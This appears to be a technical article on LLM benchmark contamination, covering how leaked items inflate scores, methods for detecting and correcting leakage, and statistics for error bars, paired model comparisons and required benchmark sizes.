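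Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, give a simple formula for the effect of a leak on one item. Let $p_0$ be the model's chance of solving the item without the leak, and $w$ the chance that it reproduces a remembered solution. If it makes an honest attempt whenever it doesn't remember, its chance of passing is

$$p = w + (1-w)\,p_0, \qquad\text{so the gain is}\qquad p - p_0 = w(1-p_0).$$

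With $w = 0.5$, a leak raises the pass rate by 40 points on an item the model would otherwise solve 20% of the time, and by 5 points on one it would otherwise solve 90% of the time. Leaks therefore raise scores most on items the model would otherwise fail. They also raise a weak model's score more than a strong one's if both have memorized the items equally well.

### How much a known number of copies adds

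For most models, nobody outside the developer knows how often an item appeared in training. An exception is Hubble, a family of open models that Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) built for research on memorisation. They trained pairs of models on the same text, but added benchmark items, including some from MMLU, to the training data of one model in each pair. They chose at random whether an item would appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Without random assignment, the most copied items might also be the easiest, and nobody could isolate the effect of copying. The inserted text, which also included book passages and biographies, made up only 0.016% of the larger training set of 500 billion tokens.

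Zhang and Stadie calculated the gains from the published scores of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The figures are averages over MMLU and three common-sense tests (PIQA, HellaSwag and WinoGrande).

| Copies of each item | 0 | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated model minus clean model (points) | −2.2 | −1.0 | +5.3 | +18.6 | +35.8 | +38.1 |
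| Gain after correction (points) | 0 | +1.1 | +7.5 | +20.7 | +38.0 | +40.3 |

The correction is necessary because two separately trained models score slightly differently even on items that neither has seen. Here the contaminated model scored 2.2 points lower on those items, so each figure in the second row is 2.2 points higher than the one in the first, apart from rounding.

The gain from one copy is too small to distinguish from zero. The gain from four copies is somewhat uncertain, because the clean model's accuracy varied by up to about 5 points between the groups of items. The gains from 16 or more copies are far too large for such differences to explain.

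These figures can't be used to estimate how many points a commercial model would gain from each copy of an item. When trained on only 100 billion tokens, the 8-billion-parameter model gained from a single copy on some benchmarks, because one copy was a larger share of its training data. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the larger Hubble models, which would dilute each copy further. But the larger Hubble models needed fewer copies than the smaller ones to memorize an item, and commercial models are often much larger.

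Memorization also depends on when the items appear in training. When Wei, Godbole and colleagues inserted them only in the first quarter of training, a model with 1 billion parameters no longer showed signs of having memorized them by the end. Inserting them in the last quarter led to stronger memorization than spreading them over the whole run. A benchmark that leaks into the final stages of training is therefore more worrying than one in web text used early in training.

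The Hubble models' memorization was also quite narrow. Apart from small gains on two benchmarks, they did no better on unseen items from the contaminated tests, and they did worse on WinoGrande. Training on paraphrases of MMLU questions did not enable the model to answer the originals. When WinoGrande items appeared in training as multiple-choice questions, more copies lowered accuracy on the same items in fill-in-the-blank form.

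### Practice that helps on unseen items

Fine-tuning can have a broader effect. Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or reworded equivalents of the items in one half, and then tested it on the original items from both halves. MuSR, the first benchmark in the table, consists of reasoning problems set in short stories.

| Training material | Gain on the half used in training | Gain on the other half |
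|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies or equivalents | about 20 points | about 20 points |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 11.5 | 6.5 |
| MBPP, exact copies | 17 | 9 |
| MBPP, equivalents | 2 | 7 |

Scores on related benchmarks, such as HumanEval for MBPP, generally did not rise. The model had apparently learnt something about MBPP-style items that did not carry over to other short Python functions, which supports treating even equivalent items as contamination. However, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked solutions used in training, and a better teacher model produced larger gains, so part of the gain may have come from Olmo 3 picking up some of the teacher's way of reasoning.

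The results probably differ from Hubble's because Hubble's items were a tiny part of a long pretraining run, while Olmo 3 saw worked solutions in a short, concentrated final stage. In that kind of training, even 4 equivalents per 10,000 training examples, the rate Spiesberger and colleagues estimate is natural, raised scores on unseen MuSR items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5. They found no MuSR equivalents in Olmo 3's actual training data, though, so the experiment shows what effect such a rate can have, not whether it affected a published score.

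A model can practice a test's format without seeing equivalents of the test items. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two early assistants built on Meta's LLaMA, for examples of the tasks in its tests. It concluded that small sets of these examples can improve scores. But the fine-tuning also taught both models to follow instructions, so comparing them with plain LLaMA doesn't isolate the effect of the task examples.

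One remedy is to train every model on the same practice material before the test, so that earlier practice matters less. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) points out that this depends on suitable material. MMLU's official training set is mostly reading comprehension, while its test set covers general knowledge. On reasoning tasks, the same model can also score quite differently depending on the training set.

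### Searching the training data

Anyone with access to the training data can search it for the items, usually by looking for shared strings. OpenAI searched for runs of 13 matching words for GPT-3 and 50 matching characters for GPT-4. Spiesberger and colleagues had found equivalents of MBPP items and of a set of Codeforces problems in Olmo 3's training data, and they tried several such methods on these equivalents.

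| Method | Codeforces equivalents caught | MBPP equivalents caught |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3's 13-word match | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| GPT-4's 50-character match | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5's full procedure | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| All methods tested, combined | 10.87% | 0.57% |

The Olmo team had already filtered the data, so the remaining equivalents were the kind that such filters tend to miss. The methods would catch more in raw text. Even so, a developer's statement that it removed overlapping text is good evidence only that it removed near-verbatim copies.

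Searching by meaning finds more matches, but some are false. Spiesberger and colleagues turned each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, picked the training examples closest to each item and asked a language model whether each example was equivalent to the item. When checked against human labels, the model had wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the non-equivalent pairs. At that rate, 100 non-equivalent candidates would produce at least one false match for almost any item ($1 - 0.945^{100}$ is more than 99%). The finding that all MBPP items have an equivalent therefore depends on a second, stronger model, which rechecked the matches.

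Finding copies also doesn't show how much they contributed to the score. *DataComp-LM* (2024) tested this for MMLU by removing matching questions and options from its training data and training the model again. The score did not fall from its original 51.8%. Any verbatim copies in that dataset evidently added little to the score of this 7-billion-parameter model, although the search would have missed reworded questions.

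### Completing truncated items

When the training data are secret, an evaluator can test whether a model has memorized an item by showing it the first part and checking whether it reproduces the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied this test to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, which had scored unusually well on MATH-500. Given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question with "$2^{24}$ a perfect $n$th power?" and gave the correct answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up a different question about divisors from the same words.

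The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly.

| Test | Part shown | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 80% | 65.8% | 40.2% | 17.8% |
| MATH-500 | 60% | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500 | 40% | 39.2% | 8.2% | 0.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 60% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

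LiveMathBench and the 2025 AIME are newer than Qwen2.5, so they show how often a model can guess the ending of a problem it has not seen in training. When the model is given the first 60% of a problem, that rate is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right final answer to 53.6% of MATH-500 problems from only the first 60% of the text, compared with 2.4% for Llama and 2.0% for the same Qwen model on LiveMathBench. These results leave little doubt that Qwen2.5 saw many MATH-500 problems in training.

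Evidence that Qwen2.5 remembers MATH-500 problems doesn't show how many points of its score come from memory, because it may remember a problem that it could have solved anyway. Earlier research had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5's MATH-500 score even when it rewarded answers at random. Wu, Zhang and colleagues reproduced this result, then repeated the training with newly generated arithmetic problems, on which only correct rewards gave a steady improvement. They concluded that the random rewards had helped Qwen2.5 retrieve memorised answers to MATH-500. However, long arithmetic expressions are very different from competition problems, which could also explain part of the difference in results.

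The completion test misses reworded items and solutions that leaked without the question. It also works poorly on items with predictable endings, so it needs new items, or a model from another family, for comparison.

A more sensitive test uses the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of an item, since text the model was trained on tends to get higher ones. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried four such detectors on the Hubble models. For MMLU items with one copy in the training data, the detectors scored a leaked item above a clean one 53% to 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to between 68% and 79% at 16 copies, and was close to 100% at 64 or more.

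Judging by the gains in the Hubble table, these detectors work when contamination raises scores the most and fail when it barely raises them. In the harder cases in between, such as sixteen copies, scores rose by about 21 points on average, but a detector could still easily misjudge an individual item. The detectors also need probabilities that many commercial models don't provide.

### Rewriting the items

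Another approach is to change the items and compare scores. The score should fall if the model relies on remembered wording, and stay about the same if it understands the problem. *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents* (2024) used language models to rewrite several benchmarks. GPT-4-Turbo scored 15.7% lower on the rewritten MMLU than on the original, but was still the strongest model tested.

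Scores fell more on MMLU than on GSM8K's word problems, a difference the paper links to memorised knowledge. But the paper applied all five rewriting rules to MMLU and only two to GSM8K, so the heavier rewriting could explain it. Rewriting can also make an item harder or introduce an error, as Thomas and Thomas found in MathCheck.

*ALGOBENCH* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) deliberately alters contest problems so that the original solution no longer works. For instance, a program that sums parts of a fixed list can compute running totals once and use them to answer every query. If the altered problem lets the list change between queries, those totals go out of date and the program needs a different data structure. Five older models averaged 85.1% on the original problems and 53.6% on the altered ones. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 scored an average of 33.3 points lower on the altered problems.

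These drops don't measure contamination, because the altered problems need a different algorithm and may be harder. Models often reused the old algorithm, but they did so more often when Song and colleagues put the original problem in the prompt. Reusing it therefore doesn't prove that a model remembered the solution from training. Altered problems are better suited to testing whether a model can adapt a known method.

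### LiveCodeBench before and after the cutoff

When benchmark problems are dated, evaluators can compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training cutoff, without rewriting any of them. A sudden drop at the cutoff suggests that the model had seen the earlier problems. Jain and colleagues found such drops in several models on LiveCodeBench.

DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model passed about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released the model. GPT-4o's score dropped on LeetCode problems from November 2023, around its cutoff. Codestral, a coding model from Mistral, scored 36.5% on problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones. Scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable. GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini-Pro, Mistral Large and the Claude 3 models showed no comparable fall.

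The monthly figures are noisy, since LiveCodeBench had only about 18 LeetCode problems per month at the time. Scores can also fall because later contests contain harder problems, which would affect every model, including those that have seen none of the problems. The other models' scores stayed steady, which is evidence against this explanation for DeepSeek's drop, but such an informal comparison can't measure how many points the leak added to DeepSeek's score.

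Zhang and Stadie show that comparing scores from before and after a model's cutoff can be misleading. They gave five leading models forecasting questions whose outcomes became known only after the models' cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older half of the questions, probably because a model's general knowledge is freshest around its cutoff and less useful for later events. Fresh knowledge matters less for programming puzzles, but changes in difficulty can create the same pattern. Zhang and Stadie also prove that scores and dates alone can't distinguish leakage from a change in performance with another cause, however many items there are. A steady score therefore doesn't rule out leakage, because easier late problems could hide it.

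### Subtracting the fall in control models

The missing information can come from control models whose cutoffs lie after all the problems. Such a model may have trained on any of them, but nothing in its training changes at the other model's cutoff. If its score falls there, the later problems are probably harder. The correction subtracts this fall from that of the model under test:

$$\text{estimated leakage} = (\text{before} - \text{after})_{\text{tested model}} - (\text{before} - \text{after})_{\text{controls}}.$$

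Suppose the tested model falls from 60% to 45% and the controls fall from 80% to 74%. The estimate is 15 − 6 = 9 points. The controls can be much stronger than the tested model, but the calculation assumes that a change in difficulty changes both scores by the same number of points.

Zhang and Stadie applied this to LiveCodeBench problems from the 160 days before and after each model's cutoff. They used published results for the first two models in the table and ran the other four themselves, once per problem, with different controls.

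| Model | Cutoff | Estimated leakage (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | October 2023 | +9.0 | entirely above zero |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | April 2024 | +9.5 | entirely above zero |
| GPT-5 Mini | May 2024 | +0.5 | −5.8 to +7.2 |
| DeepSeek V3, March 2025 version | July 2024 | +5.1 | −1.3 to +11.5 |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | −11.9 | −18.5 to −5.1 |
| Kimi K2, September 2025 version | December 2024 | −0.2 | −7.8 to +7.5 |

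The evidence is strongest for GPT-4o. When Zhang and Stadie tested false cutoff dates for it, they found no significant jump. The estimate also hardly changed when they compared easy, medium and hard problems separately. The estimate stayed between 8.4 and 10.0 points for windows from 100 to 300 days, although the interval excluded zero only for windows of 160 days or more. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, separating the problems by difficulty lowered the estimate to 7.9 points and widened the interval so that it just included zero.

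One of the controls for these two models, DeepSeek-R1, may be unsuitable. Zhang and Stadie treat its training cutoff as later than the last problem, which is from April 2025. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) lists cutoffs of October 2023 for the original version and July 2024 for the update. If the control's training data stops including leaked problems at the same time as GPT-4o's, the comparison would hide some of GPT-4o's leakage. The choice of control makes little difference here, since the estimate for GPT-4o is 9.4 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the only control and 8.6 with DeepSeek-R1.

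GPT-5's result is a more serious problem for the method. Leaked solutions should not make a model 12 points worse on the problems it might have seen. Zhang and Stadie conclude that the controls improved on the later problems relative to GPT-5 for some other reason, so the assumption of equal change failed. A similar mismatch could in principle produce +9 points for another model, so the checks at other dates are essential. DeepSeek V3 failed them, because its only significant jumps were at April and May 2024 rather than at its July cutoff.

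The estimates also apply only to problems published around the cutoff. Subtracting 9 points from GPT-4o's score on the whole benchmark would be wrong because older solutions had more time to spread online and may have leaked more. Zhang and Stadie tried to extend the correction to all problems, but the result for this version of GPT-4o ranged from −10.5 to +17.2 points, depending on the method.

### When a language model rewrites the dated problems

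Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OpenAI's o4-mini to reword 400 LiveCodeBench problems so that the original algorithms still solved them. They then tested GPT-4 and GPT-4o on problems from before and after the models' training cutoffs. With the reworded problems, pass rates no longer fell clearly after the cutoff.

This is some evidence that the original fall came from memory. If later contests were harder, the reworded versions should be harder too, and the fall should remain. But a model that recognises old problems by their wording would lose that advantage once they were reworded. The evidence covers only two models, and poor rewrites could have obscured the pattern by lowering scores on all problems.

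The absence of a drop in scores after the training cutoff does not show that the reworded problems are free from contamination. Zhang, Dev and colleagues made this point with questions based on dated research papers. On 1,643 questions that a language model wrote from the papers, eight models scored 2.2 points higher when the papers came from after their cutoffs than when they came from before. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken directly from abstracts, scores mostly fell after the cutoff. The pre-cutoff papers could have been in the training data in both cases, and only the form of the question differed.

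They then took 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo 2, an earlier open model from the Olmo family, and used influence functions to estimate which training documents contributed most to an answer. Among 10,000 documents, this method ranked the source paper first for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the questions written by a language model. Rewriting seems to weaken the link between a question and its source, but the source is still in the training data. A benchmark with reworded items may therefore give a fairer score, but a steady score on it doesn't prove that the model hasn't seen the source material.

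### Does contamination change the ranking?

Seeing test items in training can change how models rank, because the evidence suggests that it often raises some models' scores more than others'. Qwen2.5 had seen many MATH-500 problems that Llama 3.1 apparently had not, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet seem to have gained about 9 points on LiveCodeBench around their cutoffs. That is more than twice the gap between first and twentieth place on Vals AI's final list. Large leads can still hold, as GPT-4-Turbo's did on the rewritten MMLU.

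The effect of having seen the items appears to be getting smaller. Wu, He and colleagues studied SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench, two bug-fixing benchmarks with public leaderboards. Their method first tests whether a model can complete unusual pieces of code from a project, since success suggests that it trained on that project. It then checks whether the project's last version before the model's cutoff already contained the repair. Removing the flagged items lowered the top ten systems' pass rates on medium-difficulty tasks by more than 20% relative to the original figures. The reduction shrank from 40% for systems from 2023 to 5% for those from 2025.

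Wu, He and colleagues attribute the decline to newer models' ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The same follows from the formula at the start of this section, since leaks add little on items a model could solve anyway. The effect can therefore shrink even if just as much data has leaked. The figures also depend on the remaining items being as difficult as the removed ones, since otherwise part of the fall comes from a change in difficulty.

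The LiveCodeBench results for newer models are consistent with a smaller effect but don't establish it, because the intervals for GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2 allow a gain of about 7 points. In their forecasting tests, Zhang and Stadie also found a significant jump at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff when they compared its forecasts with those that related models had made before the outcomes were known. A comparison with models from other developers showed a smaller jump that could be due to chance.

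Contamination probably explains less of a strong model's score than it did in 2023. It can still determine the ranking of models that score near the maximum, where a gain of even 2 points may be larger than the gap between adjacent models.

### What an evaluator can do without the training data

The safest option is to test on items written after every model in the comparison came out. For current models, that rules out all public releases of LiveCodeBench. The evaluator can use new contest problems, or private items if they do not publish them or send them to a service that may train on them. Even a small new set is a useful check on a larger old one. If model A leads model B by 6 points on the old items but trails on the new ones, the old lead is suspect, though the new set may be too small to be conclusive.

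If only old items are available, the evaluator can run the completion test on a sample and compare each model's results with its results on recent problems. For separate evidence, the evaluator can rewrite the items, have people check the rewrites, and measure how far each model's score drops. Rewriting may make the items harder for every model, so the difference between two models' drops is more informative than either drop alone. If one model drops 12 points and another drops 4, general difficulty doesn't easily explain the 8-point difference.

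Developers can do more, and an evaluator can ask them to. Wei, Li and colleagues propose that developers deliberately add a few test items to the training data a known number of times. These planted items show how a memory detector responds to real leaks in that particular model, and about ten can be enough to calibrate a simple detector. The developer can then adjust each item's score:

$$\text{adjusted score} = c\,q + (1-c)\,y,$$

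where $y$ is the recorded grade, $c$ the estimated probability that the item leaked, and $q$ the estimated probability that the model would have solved it anyway. A right answer with $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.5$ counts as 0.6 instead of 1. Simply dropping suspicious items works only if they are as difficult as the rest. If mostly hard items leaked, the remaining set is too easy and the corrected score is still too high. The method has worked in simulations with the Hubble models, but estimating $q$ takes far more data than calibrating the detector.

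When none of this is possible, the evaluator can at least work out how much memory it would take to explain a lead. Suppose model A scores $s$, model B scores $r$, and A is really no better than B. By the formula for leaked items, A would have to reproduce a remembered solution in a share

$$m = \frac{s-r}{1-r}$$

of its attempts, assuming that B's score is clean and that easy and hard items leaked equally. A lead of 84% over 80% requires 20%, and a lead of 70% over 40% requires 50%. For the 0.2-point lead at the top of Vals AI's MATH-500 list, about 5% is enough. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from their first 60%, so a share of 5% or even 20% is quite plausible on an old public benchmark.

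## Putting an error bar on a score and on a difference

Even with a sound grader and items the model has never seen, a score depends partly on chance. The model might have answered some items differently on another attempt, and the benchmark might have included different items. An error bar shows how far these two kinds of chance could plausibly move the score. It does not cover a faulty answer key, leaked items or a different prompt, any of which can move a score further than chance does.

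### When the items count as a sample

The usual formulas treat the items as a random sample from a much larger population of similar items. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with 100 true-or-false questions, of which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if both models give the same answers on every run, B's lead is weak evidence that it is better. A model that can correctly answer half of the population gets 50 right on average, but the count typically varies by about 5 from one set of 100 questions to another.

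The usual formulas give intervals that are too wide when only the benchmark's own items matter, as NIST shows for GPQA Diamond. Wang's examples of such cases are a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. Two models can also differ significantly on the benchmark's own items but not over the wider population of items.

Other benchmarks contain items chosen for a particular reason. *sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) presents 60 software engineering tasks, each built around a place where a leading model had failed. A pass rate of 50% on these tasks is therefore not an estimate for ordinary engineering work. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the error bar without correcting the selection bias.

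### The error bar for one score

With one attempt per item, every score is 0 or 1. The variance of such scores, which is their average squared distance from the mean, is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. Averaging $n$ independent scores divides the variance by $n$, and the standard error is the square root of the result:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true rate. The table shows the intervals for a model that scores 80%.

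| Benchmark | Items | Standard error (points) | Margin (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 148 | 3.3 | ±6.4 | 73.6% to 86.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 3.1 | ±6.1 | 73.9% to 86.1% |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.8 | ±3.5 | 76.5% to 83.5% |
| BigCodeBench | 1,140 | 1.2 | ±2.3 | 77.7% to 82.3% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.3 | ±0.7 | 79.3% to 80.7% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many items. The margin is widest at a pass rate of 50%, where it is ±7.7 points for HumanEval.

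If item scores can be fractions, for example because each is an average of several attempts, the evaluator should replace $p(1-p)$ with the variance of the item scores. Miller points out that Meta's Llama 3 report used $p(1-p)$ for fractional scores too, which tends to make the intervals too wide.

### Prediction noise and data noise

The variance of the item scores has two parts. Data noise comes from differences between items, since another set might have been easier or harder. Prediction noise comes from differences between attempts at the same item. If $x_i$ is the model's long-run average on item $i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its attempts at that item, then with $K$ attempts per item

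$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(x) + \text{mean}(\sigma_i^2)/K}{n}}.$$

Only the second term contains $K$, so repeated attempts reduce prediction noise but not data noise. Miller considers a case where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the items. Then $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and the average of $\sigma_i^2$ is 1/6. On a benchmark of HumanEval's size, this gives the following standard errors.

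| Attempts per item | Data variance | Prediction variance | Standard error on 164 items (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.167 | 3.9 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.042 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.017 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0.083 | 0 | 2.3 |

Most of the benefit of repeated attempts comes from the first few. An evaluator who makes ten attempts at each item must average each item's results before calculating the standard error. Treating all 1,640 answers, ten for each of 164 items, as independent would give a standard error of 1.2 points, about half the correct figure.

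Another common mistake is to run the whole benchmark several times and report the spread of the total scores as the error bar. The items are the same in every run, so this spread contains no data noise. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench's published intervals for this omission. The spread of a few totals is also a poor estimate of prediction noise. With five runs of 100 items, each passed half the time, this estimate has about 500 times the variance of one based on how much each item's score varies across runs.

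Two tests with the same average score can differ in where their noise comes from. NIST compared two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tests. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. The models answered a given question more consistently when it was a word problem about a small table than when it asked whether an argument was logically valid, but their performance varied more from question to question on the table problems. Extra attempts at each question would therefore reduce the noise more on the logic task, and extra questions would reduce it more on the table task.

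Setting the temperature to zero removes most prediction noise but can increase data noise. In Miller's example, a model's chance of getting a true-or-false item right is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more probable answer, so it always passes half the items and always fails the other half. The data variance rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance before the change, and extra attempts can no longer reduce the total. Wang saw a similar shift on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

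### Comparing two models on the same items

If a benchmark happens to contain many hard items, two models that both take it will both score lower, and the gap between them will change much less. A paired comparison takes advantage of this by using the difference on each item, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$. The average of these differences is the gap between the two pass rates. Its standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(d)}{n}}, \qquad \text{Var}(d) = \text{Var}(s_A) + \text{Var}(s_B) - 2\,\text{Cov}(s_A, s_B).$$

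The covariance term is positive when the models tend to pass and fail the same items. An unpaired comparison omits this term, which makes the error bar too wide. Random variation in A's attempt at an item is independent of random variation in B's, so the covariance comes entirely from shared difficulty. Pairing therefore reduces data noise but not prediction noise, which can be reduced by repeated attempts.

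For single attempts the calculation is short. Let $a$ be the share of items that only A passes and $b$ the share that only B passes. The difference is 1 on the first group, −1 on the second and 0 everywhere else, so

$$\text{Var}(d) = a + b - (a-b)^2.$$

Here is an invented result on HumanEval's 164 items.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A passes | 72 | 22 |
| A fails | 8 | 62 |

Model A scores 57.3% and model B 48.8%, a lead of 8.5 points. The unpaired standard error of the lead is 5.5 points, which gives a 95% interval from −2.2 to +19.3. The paired standard error is 3.3 points, which gives an interval from +2.1 to +15.0. A difference is significant at the conventional 5% level when its 95% interval excludes zero, so the lead is significant only when the evaluator pairs the two models' answers.

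The sign test, a quick check on this result, uses only the 30 items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, each disagreement would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 22 to 8 would occur about 1.6% of the time. Wang shows that the sign test and the bootstrap, which recalculates the gap on many random resamples of the items, give nearly the same answer as the paired formula when there are enough items.

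All of these methods need the result for each item. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that takes a table of these results and calculates intervals, runs paired tests and corrects for clustering.

Wang uses HumanEval to show how much pairing and averaging together reduce the standard error. For a model with a pass rate of 50%, the standard error of one score is $\sqrt{0.25/164}$, or 3.9 points. The unpaired standard error of the difference between two such scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or 5.5 points, and 1.96 times that is about 11 points.

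| Comparison | Standard error of the difference (points) | Smallest significant difference (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt per item | 6 | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged over many attempts | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one attempt per item | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, averaged over many attempts | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

Both averaging and pairing are needed, because averaging reduces the noise from luck in single attempts and pairing reduces the noise from differences in item difficulty. Using both lowers the smallest significant lead from about 18 items to between 3 and 7.

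### What measurements on many pairs of models show

To find out how typical such figures are, Wang calculated paired standard errors for more than 100,000 pairs of models across many benchmarks, concentrating on pairs with similar scores. With one attempt per item, the paired error was close to the ordinary standard error of a single score:

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} \approx \text{SE}_A = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

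The margins in the benchmark table above can therefore serve as approximate thresholds for a paired difference. To reach the threshold, two models that score around 80% need to be about 3.5 points apart on MATH-500 and about 0.7 points apart on MMLU.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both systems have the same chance of success on any given item. These chances follow a U-shaped Beta distribution, so most items are either easy or hard for both systems. Under this model, data noise and prediction noise each make up half of $p(1-p)$. Pairing cancels the data noise, and the prediction noise of the two systems adds up to $p(1-p)$.

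Even a clearly weaker model usually passes some items that a stronger one fails. The earlier Eval-Arena project compared thousands of pairs of models and found this in every comparison, according to its description on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. Some of these reversals are due to chance, so paired comparisons of single attempts still have sizeable errors.

In Wang's paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger than data noise. On MATH-500, with about 1,000 attempts per item, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half that from prediction noise. The project's website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), reports a larger gap for 150 models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per task, the paired error was 1.9 points, but data noise contributed only 0.22. The models compared must have had almost identical chances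 of success on each task for data noise to be this small, as one would expect of successive versions of one model. Averaging over repeated attempts would reduce the error less in comparisons of unrelated models.

Averaging can change the conclusion of a training experiment. Wang compared two training runs that started from the same model and were tested repeatedly on SWE-bench Verified. Run B looked better throughout, but an unpaired analysis could not distinguish it from run A. A paired analysis put B's lead at 1.7 standard errors, just short of significance. Averaging each task's results over five consecutive versions of the model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

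The rule fits poorly when models are close to random guessing on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, and when two systems share some of their actual answers. Wang's data also cover only tests that mark answers right or wrong.

A statistically significant difference can be too small to matter. Suppose model A has a 60% chance of getting each of 100 true-or-false questions right and model B has a 61% chance. Enough attempts would establish that B is better, but a user would hardly notice. If both took a majority vote over many attempts, both would score 100%.

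### How many items a comparison needs

Before running a comparison, an evaluator can work out whether the benchmark is large enough. The smallest significant difference is too low a target, because a model whose true lead is exactly that large will produce a significant result only about half the time. Miller's sample-size formula adds a requirement for power, the probability of finding a real difference:

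$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2\,\left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the true difference to detect, $\omega^2$ is the data variance of the paired difference, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the models' average prediction variances, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts per item. $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a 5% chance of a false alarm, and $z_\beta$ is 0.84 for 80% power. Their sum is 2.80, so the true difference must be 2.80 standard errors, and the formula gives the number of items needed to make the standard error that small.

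In Miller's first example, the aim is to detect a difference of 3 points. The harness scores answers by their token probabilities, so there is no prediction noise, and $\omega^2$ is 1/9. The result is

$$n = \frac{2.80^2 \times 1/9}{0.03^2} \approx 969.$$

The second example has 198 items, with $\sigma_A^2 = \sigma_B^2 = 1/6$ and the same $\omega^2$. The smallest detectable difference is 13.2 points with one attempt per item and 7.5 points with ten.

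Both examples assume independent items, paired analysis and success chances spread evenly from 0 to 1. Miller also states that the two models' success chances have a correlation of 0.5, which gives $\omega^2 = 1/12$ rather than the 1/9 used in the examples. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/3. With 1/12, the first example needs about 727 items, and the detectable differences in the second are 12.9 and 6.8 points.

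The first example has no prediction noise, and this matters much more. Miller concludes from that example that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. But if each model made one sampled attempt per item, with the prediction variances from the second example, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 3,900 items.

For single attempts, Wang's rule simplifies the estimate by letting $p(1-p)$ replace the whole bracket in the formula. Detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 1,400 items if the models score about 80%, and about 2,200 if they score about 50%. At a pass rate of 80%, MATH-500 can reliably detect differences of about 5 points or more, and HumanEval about 9 points or more. For a planned study, earlier item-level results on the same benchmark are a better source of variances than either set of assumptions.

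### Several items from one source

Items from the same source tend to pass or fail together. A model that misreads a passage may get all five questions about it wrong. If each source supplies $m$ items and $\rho$ is the correlation between scores from the same source, the variance grows by a factor that survey statisticians call the design effect:

$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With $\rho = 0$ the error bar doesn't change, and with $\rho = 1$ each source counts as a single item. For example, LiveCodeBench's 479 code execution items come from 85 problems, an average of 5.6 items per problem. If the correlation were 0.5, the design effect would be 3.3, and the 479 items would give about as much precision as 144 independent ones.

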